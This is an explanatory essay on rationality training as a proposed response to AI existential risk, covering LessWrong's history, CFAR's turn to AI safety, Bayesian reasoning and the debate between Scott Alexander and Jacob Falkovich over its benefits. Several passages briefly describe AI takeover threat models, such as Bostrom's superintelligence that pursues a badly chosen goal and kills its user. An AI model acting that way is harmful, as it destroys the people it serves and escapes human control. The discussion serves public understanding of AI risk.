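# Rationality training as a response to AI risk, and its critics

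## The rationalist community and its tie to AI risk

The rationalist community grew up in the late 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members study how people reason badly and try to reason better, mostly with tools from probability theory and cognitive psychology. The movement is unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. Many members also believe that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. The movement's founder, the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, began teaching rationality largely because he thought that work on this danger required it.

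### What rationalists mean by rationality

In his March 2009 essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that match the world. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that achieve one's goals, selfish or not. A smoker who knows the exact odds of lung cancer and wants a long life but smokes anyway is rational in the first sense but not the second. Neither kind requires giving up feelings. Yudkowsky contrasted his meaning with the rationality of Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, and he held that the laws of good reasoning apply to hunches and urges as much as to spoken arguments.

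Much of the movement's writing concerns cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in thinking. Rob Bensinger, who edited Yudkowsky's essays into a book, illustrates systematic error in *Biases* with an urn of red and white balls. Someone who draws ten balls at random may misjudge the mix through bad luck, but further draws tend to shrink the error. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, every handful contains too many red balls, and more draws only make the person surer of a wrong answer.

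*The Crazy Robot's Rebellion* (2011), a chapter of an online book about the arrival of superhuman AI, opens with the best-known example of a bias, which comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described to students a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and a philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked statements about her by likelihood, and they put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, P(A) ≥ P(A and B). The extra detail made the story more lifelike, and the students mistook that for likelihood.

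Rationalists mention Bayes's rule more than any other piece of mathematics. It gives the amount by which new evidence should shift a belief. *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, a guide on LessWrong, works through a medical case in which 20 of 100 patients have a disease. A test strip turns black for 18 of the 20 sick patients, but also for 24 of the 80 healthy ones. So 18 of the 42 patients with black strips are sick, or 43%. A doctor who sees the strip turn black should therefore raise the probability of disease from 20% to 43%, which is still less than an even chance, even though the test detects nine in ten sick patients.

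The calculation is quicker with odds. The patient's odds of being sick start at 1 to 4. A black strip is three times as common among the sick (90%) as among the healthy (30%), so the doctor multiplies by three and gets 3 to 4. If a second, independent and equally accurate test also turned black, the doctor would multiply by three again and get 9 to 4, or about 69%.

Yudkowsky conceded that full Bayesian calculations are intractable for most real problems, and he gave that as the reason for having a whole website instead of one page of axioms. Most people can still learn from Bayes to ask how likely the evidence would be if their belief were false. The LessWrong guide illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of any sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous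 sign of all, because it suggested that they were biding their time. But a lack of sabotage was more likely without a conspiracy than with one, so it could only count against Warren's suspicion, and one can see that without calculating any probabilities.

Reading about such mistakes does not stop people from making them. Bensinger reports an experiment in which people predicted that knowing the painters were famous would make it harder to judge paintings fairly. They then showed the bias they had predicted, but afterwards insisted that their ratings had been objective. This is why people are interested in rationality training, which is deliberate teaching or practice that aims to improve either kind of rationality.

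### From a mailing list to a movement

Yudkowsky came to rationality through AI. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed the technology up, but he then began to worry that machines much more intelligent than people would endanger them. Around 2001 he started SL4, a mailing list for people interested in such futures, and the discussions exasperated him. According to *History of Less Wrong*, the community's own wiki account by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, he tried to teach people Bayes's theorem, failed, and went quiet to work on AI safety himself. When that work went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought it required until there was a culture that could support him and supply more researchers. *My recollection of how this all got started*, by an early participant, tells a similar story. Its author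 recalls being so bad at basic Bayesian reasoning in one exchange that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the subject in frustration. In both of these insiders' recollections, the worry about AI came before the teaching.

The teaching took the form of blog posts. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main contributors. In *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019), Bloom describes its theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky says he posted there daily from August 2007 to May 2009, while the blog drew about 250,000 page views a month. In February 2009 he launched LessWrong as a community site and used his old posts as its first content. People other than the administrators could post from 5 March, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*.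 Readers call the essays of 2006 to 2009 the Sequences, which are the closest thing the movement has to a founding text.

Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction that uses J. K. Rowling's characters to illustrate ideas about science and reasoning. He directed its readers to LessWrong. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through the story.

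Around 2013, many core members of the movement stopped posting on LessWrong. Deku-shrub and colleagues attribute this partly to the growth of an in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area and partly to writers wanting their own blogs. Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular contributors, started Slate Star Codex that year, and a good share of LessWrong's audience followed him. He now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. LessWrong reached a low point in 2016 and 2017. It was rebuilt in 2018 and gained a companion site for technical discussion of AI, the AI Alignment Forum.

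The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It worked for years on how to design an AI that would stay friendly to people. Since 2023 it has prioritised policy and public persuasion, and has called for an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, runs residential workshops on reasoning. By 2015 Yudkowsky had come to think that the largest mistake in his essays was teaching a theory without working out how people would practise it, and he looked to CFAR to correct this.

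The movement also overlaps heavily with effective altruism, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The web edition of Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, the edited Sequences, credits the essays with ideas that formed substantial parts of that community. Surveys of effective altruists indicate that the tie was close but later loosened. The share of respondents who had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 to 8.2% in 2020.

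### Why AI risk seems to call for foresight

AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. It falls within the wider category of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. One of his examples is a superintelligence, a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, whose makers have given it the wrong goal. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A badly chosen goal and the power to pursue it are enough to cause this, even without malice. Bostrom also explained that people learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by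 suffering them and then changing their habits. With an existential disaster "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", since nobody would be left in a position to use the lesson. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, press this point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Adler explains in his review of the book, they think people could achieve safe superintelligence by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did with aircraft, if the early failures left someone alive to try again.

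Rationality matters here because, if people cannot wait for the disaster and learn from it, they have to foresee it by argument, and biases can distort their reasoning. How much they must rely on argument is disputed. In a passage that a reader quoted under the LessWrong essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get a superintelligence right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that try. The first claim may be true, but it does not imply the second, and Christiano expects people to learn a lot from those earlier attempts. If he is right, ordinary research and engineering can do much of what Yudkowsky relies on foresight to do.

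Others doubt the danger itself. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the extinction thesis unproven. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals people intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

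### Three claims, and the question of the margin

*The Crazy Robot’s Rebellion* ends by summarizing the movement's hope that people who really want the truth will spend thousands of hours on the laws of thought and on their own failings, and will start to get what they want more often. It adds that "maybe we’ll even be able to navigate an intelligence explosion successfully". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. This hope depends on at least three claims, any of which could be false.

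Psychologists can, at least in principle, test the claim that training improves reasoning, but it is harder to establish than it looks. A student who can name thirty biases, or who no longer falls for the Linda problem, may reason no better about a job offer or a research plan. The training has to transfer, meaning that students can use the skill on problems unlike those on which they learned it. Training might even make reasoning worse. According to the same chapter, the most knowledgeable people are more prone to several biases because they have more knowledge with which to dispute facts they dislike.

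Someone could accept that training improves reasoning and still doubt that better reasoning would improve outcomes on AI. Suppose that companies race to build powerful systems because each expects its rivals to go ahead regardless. Executives might understand this clearly and race anyway, in which case the remedy would be treaties or laws. Someone else might think that good reasoning is decisive but that training is useless. That person would close the workshops, find people who already reason well, and put them in charge.

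The most ambitious claim is that rationality training is a better use of money and time than any alternative, such as technical research or lobbying. Defending it requires showing that the other two claims are true and comparing training with the alternatives.

That comparison depends on marginal returns, meaning the benefit from one more unit of effort. Someone checking a long letter for typing errors might find twenty on the first reading, three on the second and one on the third. The average is eight per reading, but whether a fourth is worthwhile depends on the marginal return, which has fallen to one error or fewer. So it is consistent to believe that careful reasoning has done humanity immense good and also that an intelligent adult who knows some science would gain almost nothing from another hundred hours of practice. Economists say that returns diminish when each further unit of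 effort adds less than the last, but returns can also increase. Nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number are worth very little without the tenth. Much of the argument over rationality training is about whether more practice would bring that adult little further benefit, as with rereading the letter, or a large one, as with the last digit of the telephone number.

Yudkowsky has been the chief advocate of training as a response to AI risk, and for some years he acted as though it were the best use of his time. He returned to AI research once MIRI had enough supporters to let him. Anna Salamon and others founded CFAR on the belief that people can learn to reason better and that solving the world's largest problems requires it. Scott Alexander, the best-known sceptic about how much such training adds, is himself part of the rationalist community. He coined the term "x-rationality" for techniques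 that go beyond the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, science-literate person, and argued that they add little to it. One can agree with him and still take AI risk seriously.

Other critics object to the movement more than to the training. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres group rationalism with transhumanism, effective altruism and several other ideologies they consider linked. Many "postrationalists" are former members who left because they found the community dogmatic, even cult-like, and inattentive to the parts of a good life that are hard to measure.

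## The case that better reasoning would reduce AI risk

Yudkowsky made the case at length in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in a 2008 academic book on global catastrophes. He reasoned that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, since even a reckless company needs a world to make its profits in. He concluded that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake". If he is right, people who make fewer mistakes are less likely to destroy it.

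Yudkowsky doubted that people would think better just because so much is at stake. Psychologists have often found that paying people does not remove a bias, and one pair of experimenters offered the equivalent of three months' salary. He wrote that people make these errors because they do not know how to do better, and that they would still not know if someone told them the survival of humankind depended on it.

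### How better reasoning might help

People first have to notice the danger. They tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a human extinction. Yudkowsky compared this to life on a flood plain, where people treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Other people's calm can also mislead them. In one experiment, smoke seeped under the door of a room where people were waiting. 75% of those who were alone reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky suspected that this was part of the reason so few people worked on existential risks, since everyone looks to others for signs of alarm and sees them looking calm.

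People also overestimate the chance that a long series of likely events will all happen. If humanity will be safe only if seven things go right, each with an independent 90% chance, the chance that all seven go right is 0.9⁷, or 48%. The same arithmetic also counts against predictions of disaster. If a story in which AI kills everyone needs seven things to happen, its vivid details make it seem likelier than it is. Yudkowsky answered that humanity could go extinct in many different ways, and that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. That is a good reason to worry about the total risk from all causes, but it gives less support to any particular story about AI.

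Yudkowsky once expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in much greater detail, he expected about the same benefits but had become worried. He thought that people who know little about a technology often let a good or bad feeling about it determine their view of both its benefits and its risks. By his account, closer study of the technology changed his mind, so his story is better evidence that people come to notice the danger by learning about AI than by learning about biases.

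Once people have noticed the danger, someone has to research it, often with little feedback. A programmer learns of a mistake when the program crashes, but a researcher working out how to control a machine that nobody has built may learn of one too late or never. Other people have to trust that the researcher did not look "just a little bit harder for mistakes" in the equations that pointed to an unwelcome answer. Yudkowsky caught one of his own errors before events had refuted it. He used to say that there was a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By 2008, with most of that period still ahead, he called this gibberish because he had asked himself where he could have got such precise numbers.

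Yudkowsky did not think that knowing about biases could replace knowing the subject. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight, because the physicists had left out a reaction in one form of lithium. He wrote that a committee on the risk of a physics disaster should include someone who remembers errors like this, but that this person should ideally be a physicist too. He doubted that an expert on biases who could not read the equations could check the work of physicists who knew nothing about biases.

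Researchers also have to reason together. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, made this the centre of her argument in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, posted on LessWrong in December 2016. She wrote that work on AI safety was "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology", meaning how well a group finds out what is true, than by the number of people who endorsed it. A thousand people who repeat that AI is dangerous without having followed the reasons will not help much in deciding which research to do.

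Salamon called her approach "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting", meaning that she wanted to improve people's judgement and let them reach their own conclusions rather than spread a message to more people. A Brier score measures the accuracy of predictions by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. One reader pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so the aim should be to reduce it. The same reader complained, more seriously, that the score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. This is a drawback in a measure of how well people judge rare catastrophes. If a disaster happens, someone who had given it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and someone who had given it one in a million scores 1.00, although the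 second forecast was far worse.

Finally, better reasoning might lead to better policies. Experimenters asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups' average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A public that feels the same way about human deaths will not demand much more protection from the largest disasters than from medium-sized ones. It also will not reward officials who prevent a disaster, since nobody can see one that did not happen. According to Yudkowsky, people also prefer to guard against a threat they can picture. They might pay more for diplomacy to stop one country from starting a war with a new weapon than for a defence that would work against that weapon no matter who used it.

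This evidence does more to show that people reason badly about risk than to show that training would help. The experiments concern birds, smoke and general knowledge, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that psychologists had not yet studied how people think about existential risks. He also gave little evidence that training works. In one study he described, people answered factual questions with ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, so only 2% of the right answers should have fallen outside the ranges. In fact 34% did, and 19% still did after the researchers had explained the problem at length and shown people their scores. Yudkowsky also worried that students would use research on overconfidence only to dismiss their opponents, so before discussing it he warned them about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

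### Training millions or training a few

One version of the plan is to train the public at large, raising the general level of reasoning in society, which Yudkowsky called the "sanity waterline". His March 2009 post "Raising the Sanity Waterline" treated religion as a symptom of a wider failure of reasoning and asked what one could teach people, without ever mentioning religion, that would lead them to give it up. He argued that general skills could remove many errors at once, including errors the teacher had never discussed. On this view, a saner public would be quicker to see the danger from AI, along with much else, and would produce more people able to work on it.

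Salamon has since recalled that CFAR's founders at first thought of reaching millions of people, or at least hundreds of thousands, through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson on the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it. He wanted someone with little grasp of rationality to be able to read it aloud at a meeting and teach everyone there a new skill. The founders also imagined winning over the kind of donor who gives to art museums. Notes on the Singularity Institute's plans from this period, published by the charity funder Open Philanthropy (2011), show that Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books for a general market. They also mention an idea for a panel of well-known experts who would explain the research on popular but confusing subjects such as diet, partly to demonstrate that "skill at making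 sense of the world" exists. But the same notes describe Yudkowsky going to an AI conference to make contacts for a future research team, so the institute was already courting specialists as well.

In the elite version, teachers focus on the few people who work on AI risk or might do so. CFAR had mostly adopted this approach by its first workshops in 2012. The reasons Salamon later gave had little to do with AI. She thought CFAR knew how to run a good short course for people willing to pay and practise, and she had few good ideas for reaching everyone else. She also liked the idea of students paying for their own lessons, because CFAR would then answer to them rather than to a donor who wanted other people to think differently. She later found this ironic, since donors worried about AI had helped fund CFAR while it taught hobbyists who had not necessarily come because of AI. CFAR still made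 some efforts to reach a wider public, such as helping with a class at the University of California, Berkeley, and giving more financial aid to applicants who seemed likely to teach others.

The December 2016 post narrowed the audience again, this time because of AI. Salamon wanted to improve thinking "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". She listed graduate students, researchers and managers in AI, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who would study how thinking works. One supporter, when asked who was in a position to affect AI safety, named the technology investors Elon Musk and Peter Thiel and the staff of the AI company DeepMind. The supporter also noted that Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had attended CFAR workshops before helping to found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. This example shows how training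 a few people could matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the training made a difference, because people who sign up for such a workshop may already be inclined to start such an institute.

Whether to teach better reasoning to a small group or to the wider public depends on who will make the important decisions about AI. If a few dozen researchers will determine whether the technology is safe, teaching a whole country to reason better is a slow way to improve their thinking. But if governments have to restrain the AI companies, what voters and officials understand matters more, and better reasoning among a small group in California may change little.

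### Whether the returns increase

The elite version looks best if the most skilled people also have the most to gain from further improvement. Salamon argued for this in a LessWrong comment before CFAR existed. She wrote that for people who want to reduce existential risk, there seem to be increasing marginal returns to rationality, so it is better to help one skilled rationalist up a step than to help two beginners up a much lower one. Another reader could see why a little rationality was not much use, since people whose thinking has many flaws will probably make a bad mistake somewhere in any complicated plan, but had imagined that the gains would level off. Salamon replied that they might, though not at the level of anyone she had spent much time with. She expected that each of the best rationalists she knew could at least double their effectiveness by acquiring the strengths of the others.

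Salamon had no measurements to support this, but simple arithmetic shows how it could be true. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the planner judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The chance of success is then p¹⁰, shown in the middle column of the table. The last column shows the chance of success for a plan that works if at least seven of the ten steps are judged correctly.

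| Chance of judging each step rightly | Success if all ten must be right | Success if seven are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A plan whose ten steps must all be right illustrates Salamon's claim. Raising p, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 percentage points to the plan's chance of success. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24, and going from 0.9 to 1 adds 65. The gains grow because getting one step right is worth more when the planner is likely to get the other nine right. If everyone's plans matter equally, a teacher who takes one person from 0.8 to 0.9 does more good than one who takes two people from 0.7 to 0.8, which adds 16 points in total.

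The model is only an illustration, and its assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful because mistakes often have a common cause. Someone who wrongly believes that a machine will always obey its designers may get all ten steps wrong for that one reason. In the extreme case, a single judgement settles every step, so the plan succeeds with probability p and each rise of 0.1 in p adds ten percentage points. If half of all plans are like that and half have ten independent steps, the three gains are 9, 17 and 38 points. Shared causes therefore make the returns increase less steeply or, in the extreme case, not at all.

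It matters even more whether one mistake is fatal. When seven right steps are enough, the same three improvements add 23 points, then 11, then 1. The returns diminish, so the teacher would do more good by teaching beginners. If people must get a superintelligence right on the first critical try, as Yudkowsky thinks, work on AI resembles the plan in which every step must be right. It looks more like the plan that can succeed despite some mistakes if people can learn a lot from earlier failures, as Paul Christiano expects.

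The arithmetic also doesn't show that training is worthwhile, because it includes the benefit of raising p but not the hours of practice required. Scott Alexander objects that further training would hardly raise p for people who already have good sense.

### The dispute over cause neutrality

Until December 2016, CFAR presented itself as cause-neutral, meaning it taught people to reason without favouring any particular use for the skill. Salamon's announcement therefore upset some of its supporters, including several who agreed with her about AI.

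Some readers feared that CFAR's focus on AI safety would distort what it taught. A lawyer who had attended an early workshop and made modest donations to CFAR said he would probably stop donating. He accepted that AI risk was important and did not object to special seminars for people working on it. But if the staff taught people concerned about AI all day and spent their evenings with friends who shared that concern, he thought they would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported it. They would also miss what they might have learned from people who think differently. Another reader, responding to *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, expected students to face more pressure to accept the community's view that AI safety matters, when they should be working it out for themselves.

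The lawyer also asked how CFAR would know whether it was succeeding. People working on climate change can look up the global temperature, and people working on nuclear proliferation can count the warheads they have secured. He couldn't think of a similar figure for AI risk. This is a problem for the whole case. Good judgement is so valuable in AI research because feedback is scarce, but that scarcity also makes it hard to tell whether training has improved anyone's judgement.

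In a follow-up post, Salamon promised that CFAR would give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if staff thought some of it might mislead them. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers regardless of those thinkers' beliefs, and it would not use any method on students that would work less well if they understood it. But CFAR was too small to serve every cause equally, she wrote, and would miss its best opportunities if it tried. She also admitted that she had treated badly two colleagues who joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning and said she had not intended to mislead them.

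Zolayvar, in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016), described the centre's change of aim as a partial turn to AI safety. Salamon objected to the wording. She wanted the centre to stand for "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and asked for help in putting this more clearly. She seems to have meant that teachers would do most for AI safety by sincerely pursuing good reasoning, without steering it toward a particular answer.

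Her promises covered how CFAR would treat its students, but the lawyer also worried about who those students would be. One person who had enjoyed a workshop that May, but was very sceptical of MIRI's work on AI, wrote that they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. If people like that stay away, even a fair teacher may have a class in which nobody disagrees. CFAR planned to keep running its general workshops, at least for a while. When another reader hoped that someone else would take them over, someone replied on CFAR's behalf that a varied and independent community made the art of rationality more honest, and that CFAR still needed the money.

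Some supporters saw advantages in giving up neutrality. One argued that people can make plans that depend on one another when they know that everyone around them is committed to AI safety. The same person suspected that many AI researchers dismissed the danger to avoid admitting that their own work might be harmful, and thought that training could help them notice this. A sceptic replied that AI safety researchers had a similar motive to exaggerate the danger, since without it they would be "a nobody working on a non-problem". Both could be right, in which case a teacher who wants to correct for motives has to examine the people who fear AI, including CFAR's own staff, as closely as the people who build it.

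### Which AI risks depend on human error

Yudkowsky assumed that if the world ended, it would probably be by mistake. A similar thought appears in an argument against worrying about superintelligence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assembled this argument from remarks by critics in the press and called it the argument from human frailty. According to the argument, AI could threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings. People can therefore reduce the threat by reducing those failings, which they have good reason to do anyway, and they need not spend much on scenarios of a superintelligent machine taking over.

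A rationalist might welcome the first half of this argument, because if every route to disaster involves a human failing, better people would make the world safer. But a course in reasoning would not correct all the failings that Swoboda and colleagues describe. These include selfishness and recklessness, which are failures of character, as well as failures of thought such as bias, ignorance and a lack of foresight. Organisations and communities also have failings, which may remain even if every member thinks clearly.

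Rationality training is best suited to dangers that come from misjudgement. Engineers may give a machine a goal without foreseeing how the machine will pursue it, or trust it with more than it can handle, and regulators may fail to think ahead. Yudkowsky and Salamon hoped people could learn to avoid mistakes like these.

The argument applies poorly when someone means to do harm. Swoboda and colleagues mention an AI system for designing medicines that researchers easily repurposed to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. A terrorist who used such a system would not be misjudging anything, and lessons in planning would only make the attack more likely to succeed, though good reasoning by the defenders might still prevent it. Training would also do little about companies that race each other despite understanding the risks.

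Some dangers may involve no obvious failing by anyone. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and sensibly, but whose discoveries become dangerous only in combination. A defender of the argument could reply that combining the discoveries without enough care is itself a human failing. Swoboda and colleagues concede that this reply has some merit, but point out that any harm from technology would then count as human failure if one traced the decisions back far enough. The claim would be true but would not help anyone decide what to do. To find out which failings matter, people would have to study in detail how an AI disaster might happen, which is the research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Rationality training may help people do that research, but it cannot replace it.

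Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent AI researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. An advocate of training could argue that expertise is therefore not enough and that experts need to reason better. Swoboda and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to doubt how accurately anyone can judge the danger, and suggest that more drastic steps may be necessary. It may be safer not to build advanced AI if a mistake would be fatal and people cannot be trained to avoid it.

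## The argument that the gains are limited

In April 2009, Scott Alexander posted "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great" to LessWrong under the name Yvain. He argued that the site's members expected too much from studying clear thinking, though he agreed that people reason badly and that clear thinking is worth having. Yudkowsky had proposed that anyone who taught rationality should first have succeeded at something else, for example as a mathematics professor with a few original proofs or as a day trader who retired after five years. Alexander thought this rule would exclude good teachers, because skill in extreme rationality has little to do with success elsewhere.

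### Why Alexander expected little from more training

Alexander accepted that people gain enormously by going from no sense at all to the ordinary good sense of an intelligent person, but he doubted the practical benefits of going further. By practical benefits he meant things such as money, status, popularity and scientific discovery. He expressly left out truth, philosophy and the pleasure of understanding things, and he said that Yudkowsky's essays had given him a great deal of mental clarity.

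Alexander's evidence was informal. Another member had asked LessWrong's readers to list the good that x-rationality had done them. Only a handful answered, and most of the benefits they named were not very practical. Anna Salamon, who gave one of the few impressive lists, was surprised that so few benefits were reported, since coincidence or the placebo effect alone should have produced some. Alexander added that people who have spent a long time studying something want to believe it helped. He could think of almost no practical gains of his own, and he could think of nobody who had gone from merely above average to successful because of x-rationality.

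Alexander also looked for a precedent in General Semantics, a system taught by Alfred Korzybski. Korzybski believed it could clear up the confusions that language causes, and claimed that wider use of it could have prevented the Second World War. His students did not include an unusual number of geniuses. The only person Alexander knew of who had built an empire on Korzybski's ideas was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, and Alexander thought Hubbard had kept little of their substance.

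Alexander mostly blamed weakness of will for keeping people who know more and decide better from being much more successful. He compared it to the limiting reagent in chemistry. Once a reaction has used up one ingredient, adding more of the others produces nothing. As a milder case, suppose someone makes the right decision eight times in ten but carries out only three decisions in ten. If the two are independent, that person decides rightly and follows through 24% of the time. Making nine right decisions in ten would raise this to 27%, but carrying out four in ten would raise it to 32%. Alexander offered himself as an example, since he had worked out that he ought to be studying but wrote the essay instead.

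Alexander wrote that willpower could not be the whole explanation, because someone who always picked winning stocks would need only enough of it to call a broker. He also argued that most people already reason well enough for their own purposes. They may have wild ideas about politics or religion, but they are careful when they do business. He borrowed Robin Hanson's distinction between "near" thinking, about concrete matters close at hand, and "far" thinking, about distant or abstract ones. He thought that people are already good at near thinking, and that most practical rewards come from it.

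People can also be skilled at something without knowing any explicit theory of it. The balls on a pool table obey differential equations, but nobody becomes a good player by studying calculus. Isaac Newton knew no formal theory of rationality, and Alexander doubted that Bayes's rule would have made Newton a better scientist. Success also depends on luck, looks, social skills and much else, so even a real benefit from x-rationality might be no larger than the benefit of dressing well. Alexander guessed that the correlation between x-rationality and success was "probably closer to 0.1 than to 1".

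He invited readers to check this by counting their conscious decisions for a week or a month. He asked them to note each decision in which x-rationality had at least a one-in-three chance of changing the result, and whether they followed through. In his own first few days, he almost never used x-rationality, and when he did, he often failed to follow through. He admitted that the test was badly controlled, since keeping count could make someone decide more carefully.

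One reader replied that people make predictable mistakes which better training should remove. When asking for a favour, for instance, they explain why they want it instead of why the other person might want to do it. Another reader thought that a reminder about that one mistake would work at least as well as reading all of LessWrong, which would take at least 256 times as long. The reply was that this was only one of many mistakes, and that learning the pattern behind them might be easier than remembering them all. Reading LessWrong is therefore worth the extra time only if the skill transfers to new mistakes.

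The blogger Jacob Falkovich, in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019), disagreed with Alexander about where weakness of will has its effect, and thought it mostly stops people from practising at all. Only 7% of those who answered a LessWrong survey had attended a CFAR workshop, and many visitors to the site were putting off their work. Falkovich also used his clearer moments to make plans that did not depend on willpower.

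Falkovich compared the sceptics to people in a world that has forgotten that anyone can practise basketball. Its scientists catalogue the errors in people's shots and conclude that missing is human nature. Alexander answered that rationalist techniques were not practice. Someone who wants to sell more, he argued, should practise by trying to make sales. He and Falkovich agreed that this works, and Alexander thought the remaining question was whether an hour of anything else would help more than another hour of practice.

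### What a correlation of 0.1 means

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so with a correlation of 0.1, x-rationality would account for 1% of the variation in success. If both quantities follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average in x-rationality (ahead of about 84% of people) would on average be a tenth of a standard deviation above average in success, or at the 54th percentile. Of two people chosen at random, the better reasoner would be the more successful one about 53% of the time.

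Falkovich argued that this would be a very large effect, even though it sounds negligible. He used a survey of Slate Star Codex readers, about a quarter of whom had come from LessWrong. Among the respondents, the correlation between coming from LessWrong and income was −0.01. When he raised the income of everyone from LessWrong by 25% in the data, the correlation rose only to 0.02, and the two graphs of income looked almost the same. He calculated that reaching 0.1 would require tripling their incomes. A person would certainly notice a 25% raise, but other differences between people would hide the gain from someone looking at the whole group.

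Alexander's figure is also ambiguous, because a correlation depends on what share of the population has had the training. If half has had it, a correlation of 0.1 means that the typical trained person does as well as someone at the 58th percentile of the untrained. If only one person in a hundred has had it, the same correlation puts the typical trained person at about the 84th percentile. Alexander did not say which population he had in mind, so his guess is compatible with training that greatly helps the few who take it. A correlation also would not show that the training had caused the success.

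Falkovich expected gains of around 3% a year. Compounded, that comes to 27% over eight years, and over the 37 years from age 18 to 55 it makes a person three times as successful as they would otherwise have been. Alexander expected the gains to come early and then shrink. Soon after his essay, he predicted that a first year of training, mostly in applied statistics and the main biases, would "probably do wonders", that a second would do less, and that a doctor who studied for ten years would be hardly better off than one who studied for five. He thought such classes might improve performance in some fields by 10% to 20%.

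It would take a long time to tell these forecasts apart. Suppose that training adds 10% in the first year and that the gain halves each year after that. After eight years the total gain is 21%, not far below Falkovich's 27%. After 37 years it is still 21%, while Falkovich's forecast has reached 199%. A few years of experience can show whether training helps at first, but much of the argument is about later gains.

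### Whether rationalists should be winning

Yudkowsky had described rationality as systematically winning, so for years LessWrong's members asked why they were not winning more. One reader of Alexander's essay thought they were wrong to look for winners at the very top, because good reasoners should do better than others on average but may still be rare there. If the only way to get rich were a lottery in which a million people paid a dollar each and one of them won half a million, the players would lose 50 cents each on average. Sensible people would not buy tickets, so everyone who got rich would have been foolish.

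This weakens Alexander's evidence from geniuses and tycoons, though it does not explain why so few LessWrong readers could name a practical benefit. Another reader suggested that rationality was mainly the art of not failing. If so, much of its benefit would be avoided failures, which people might not think to list.

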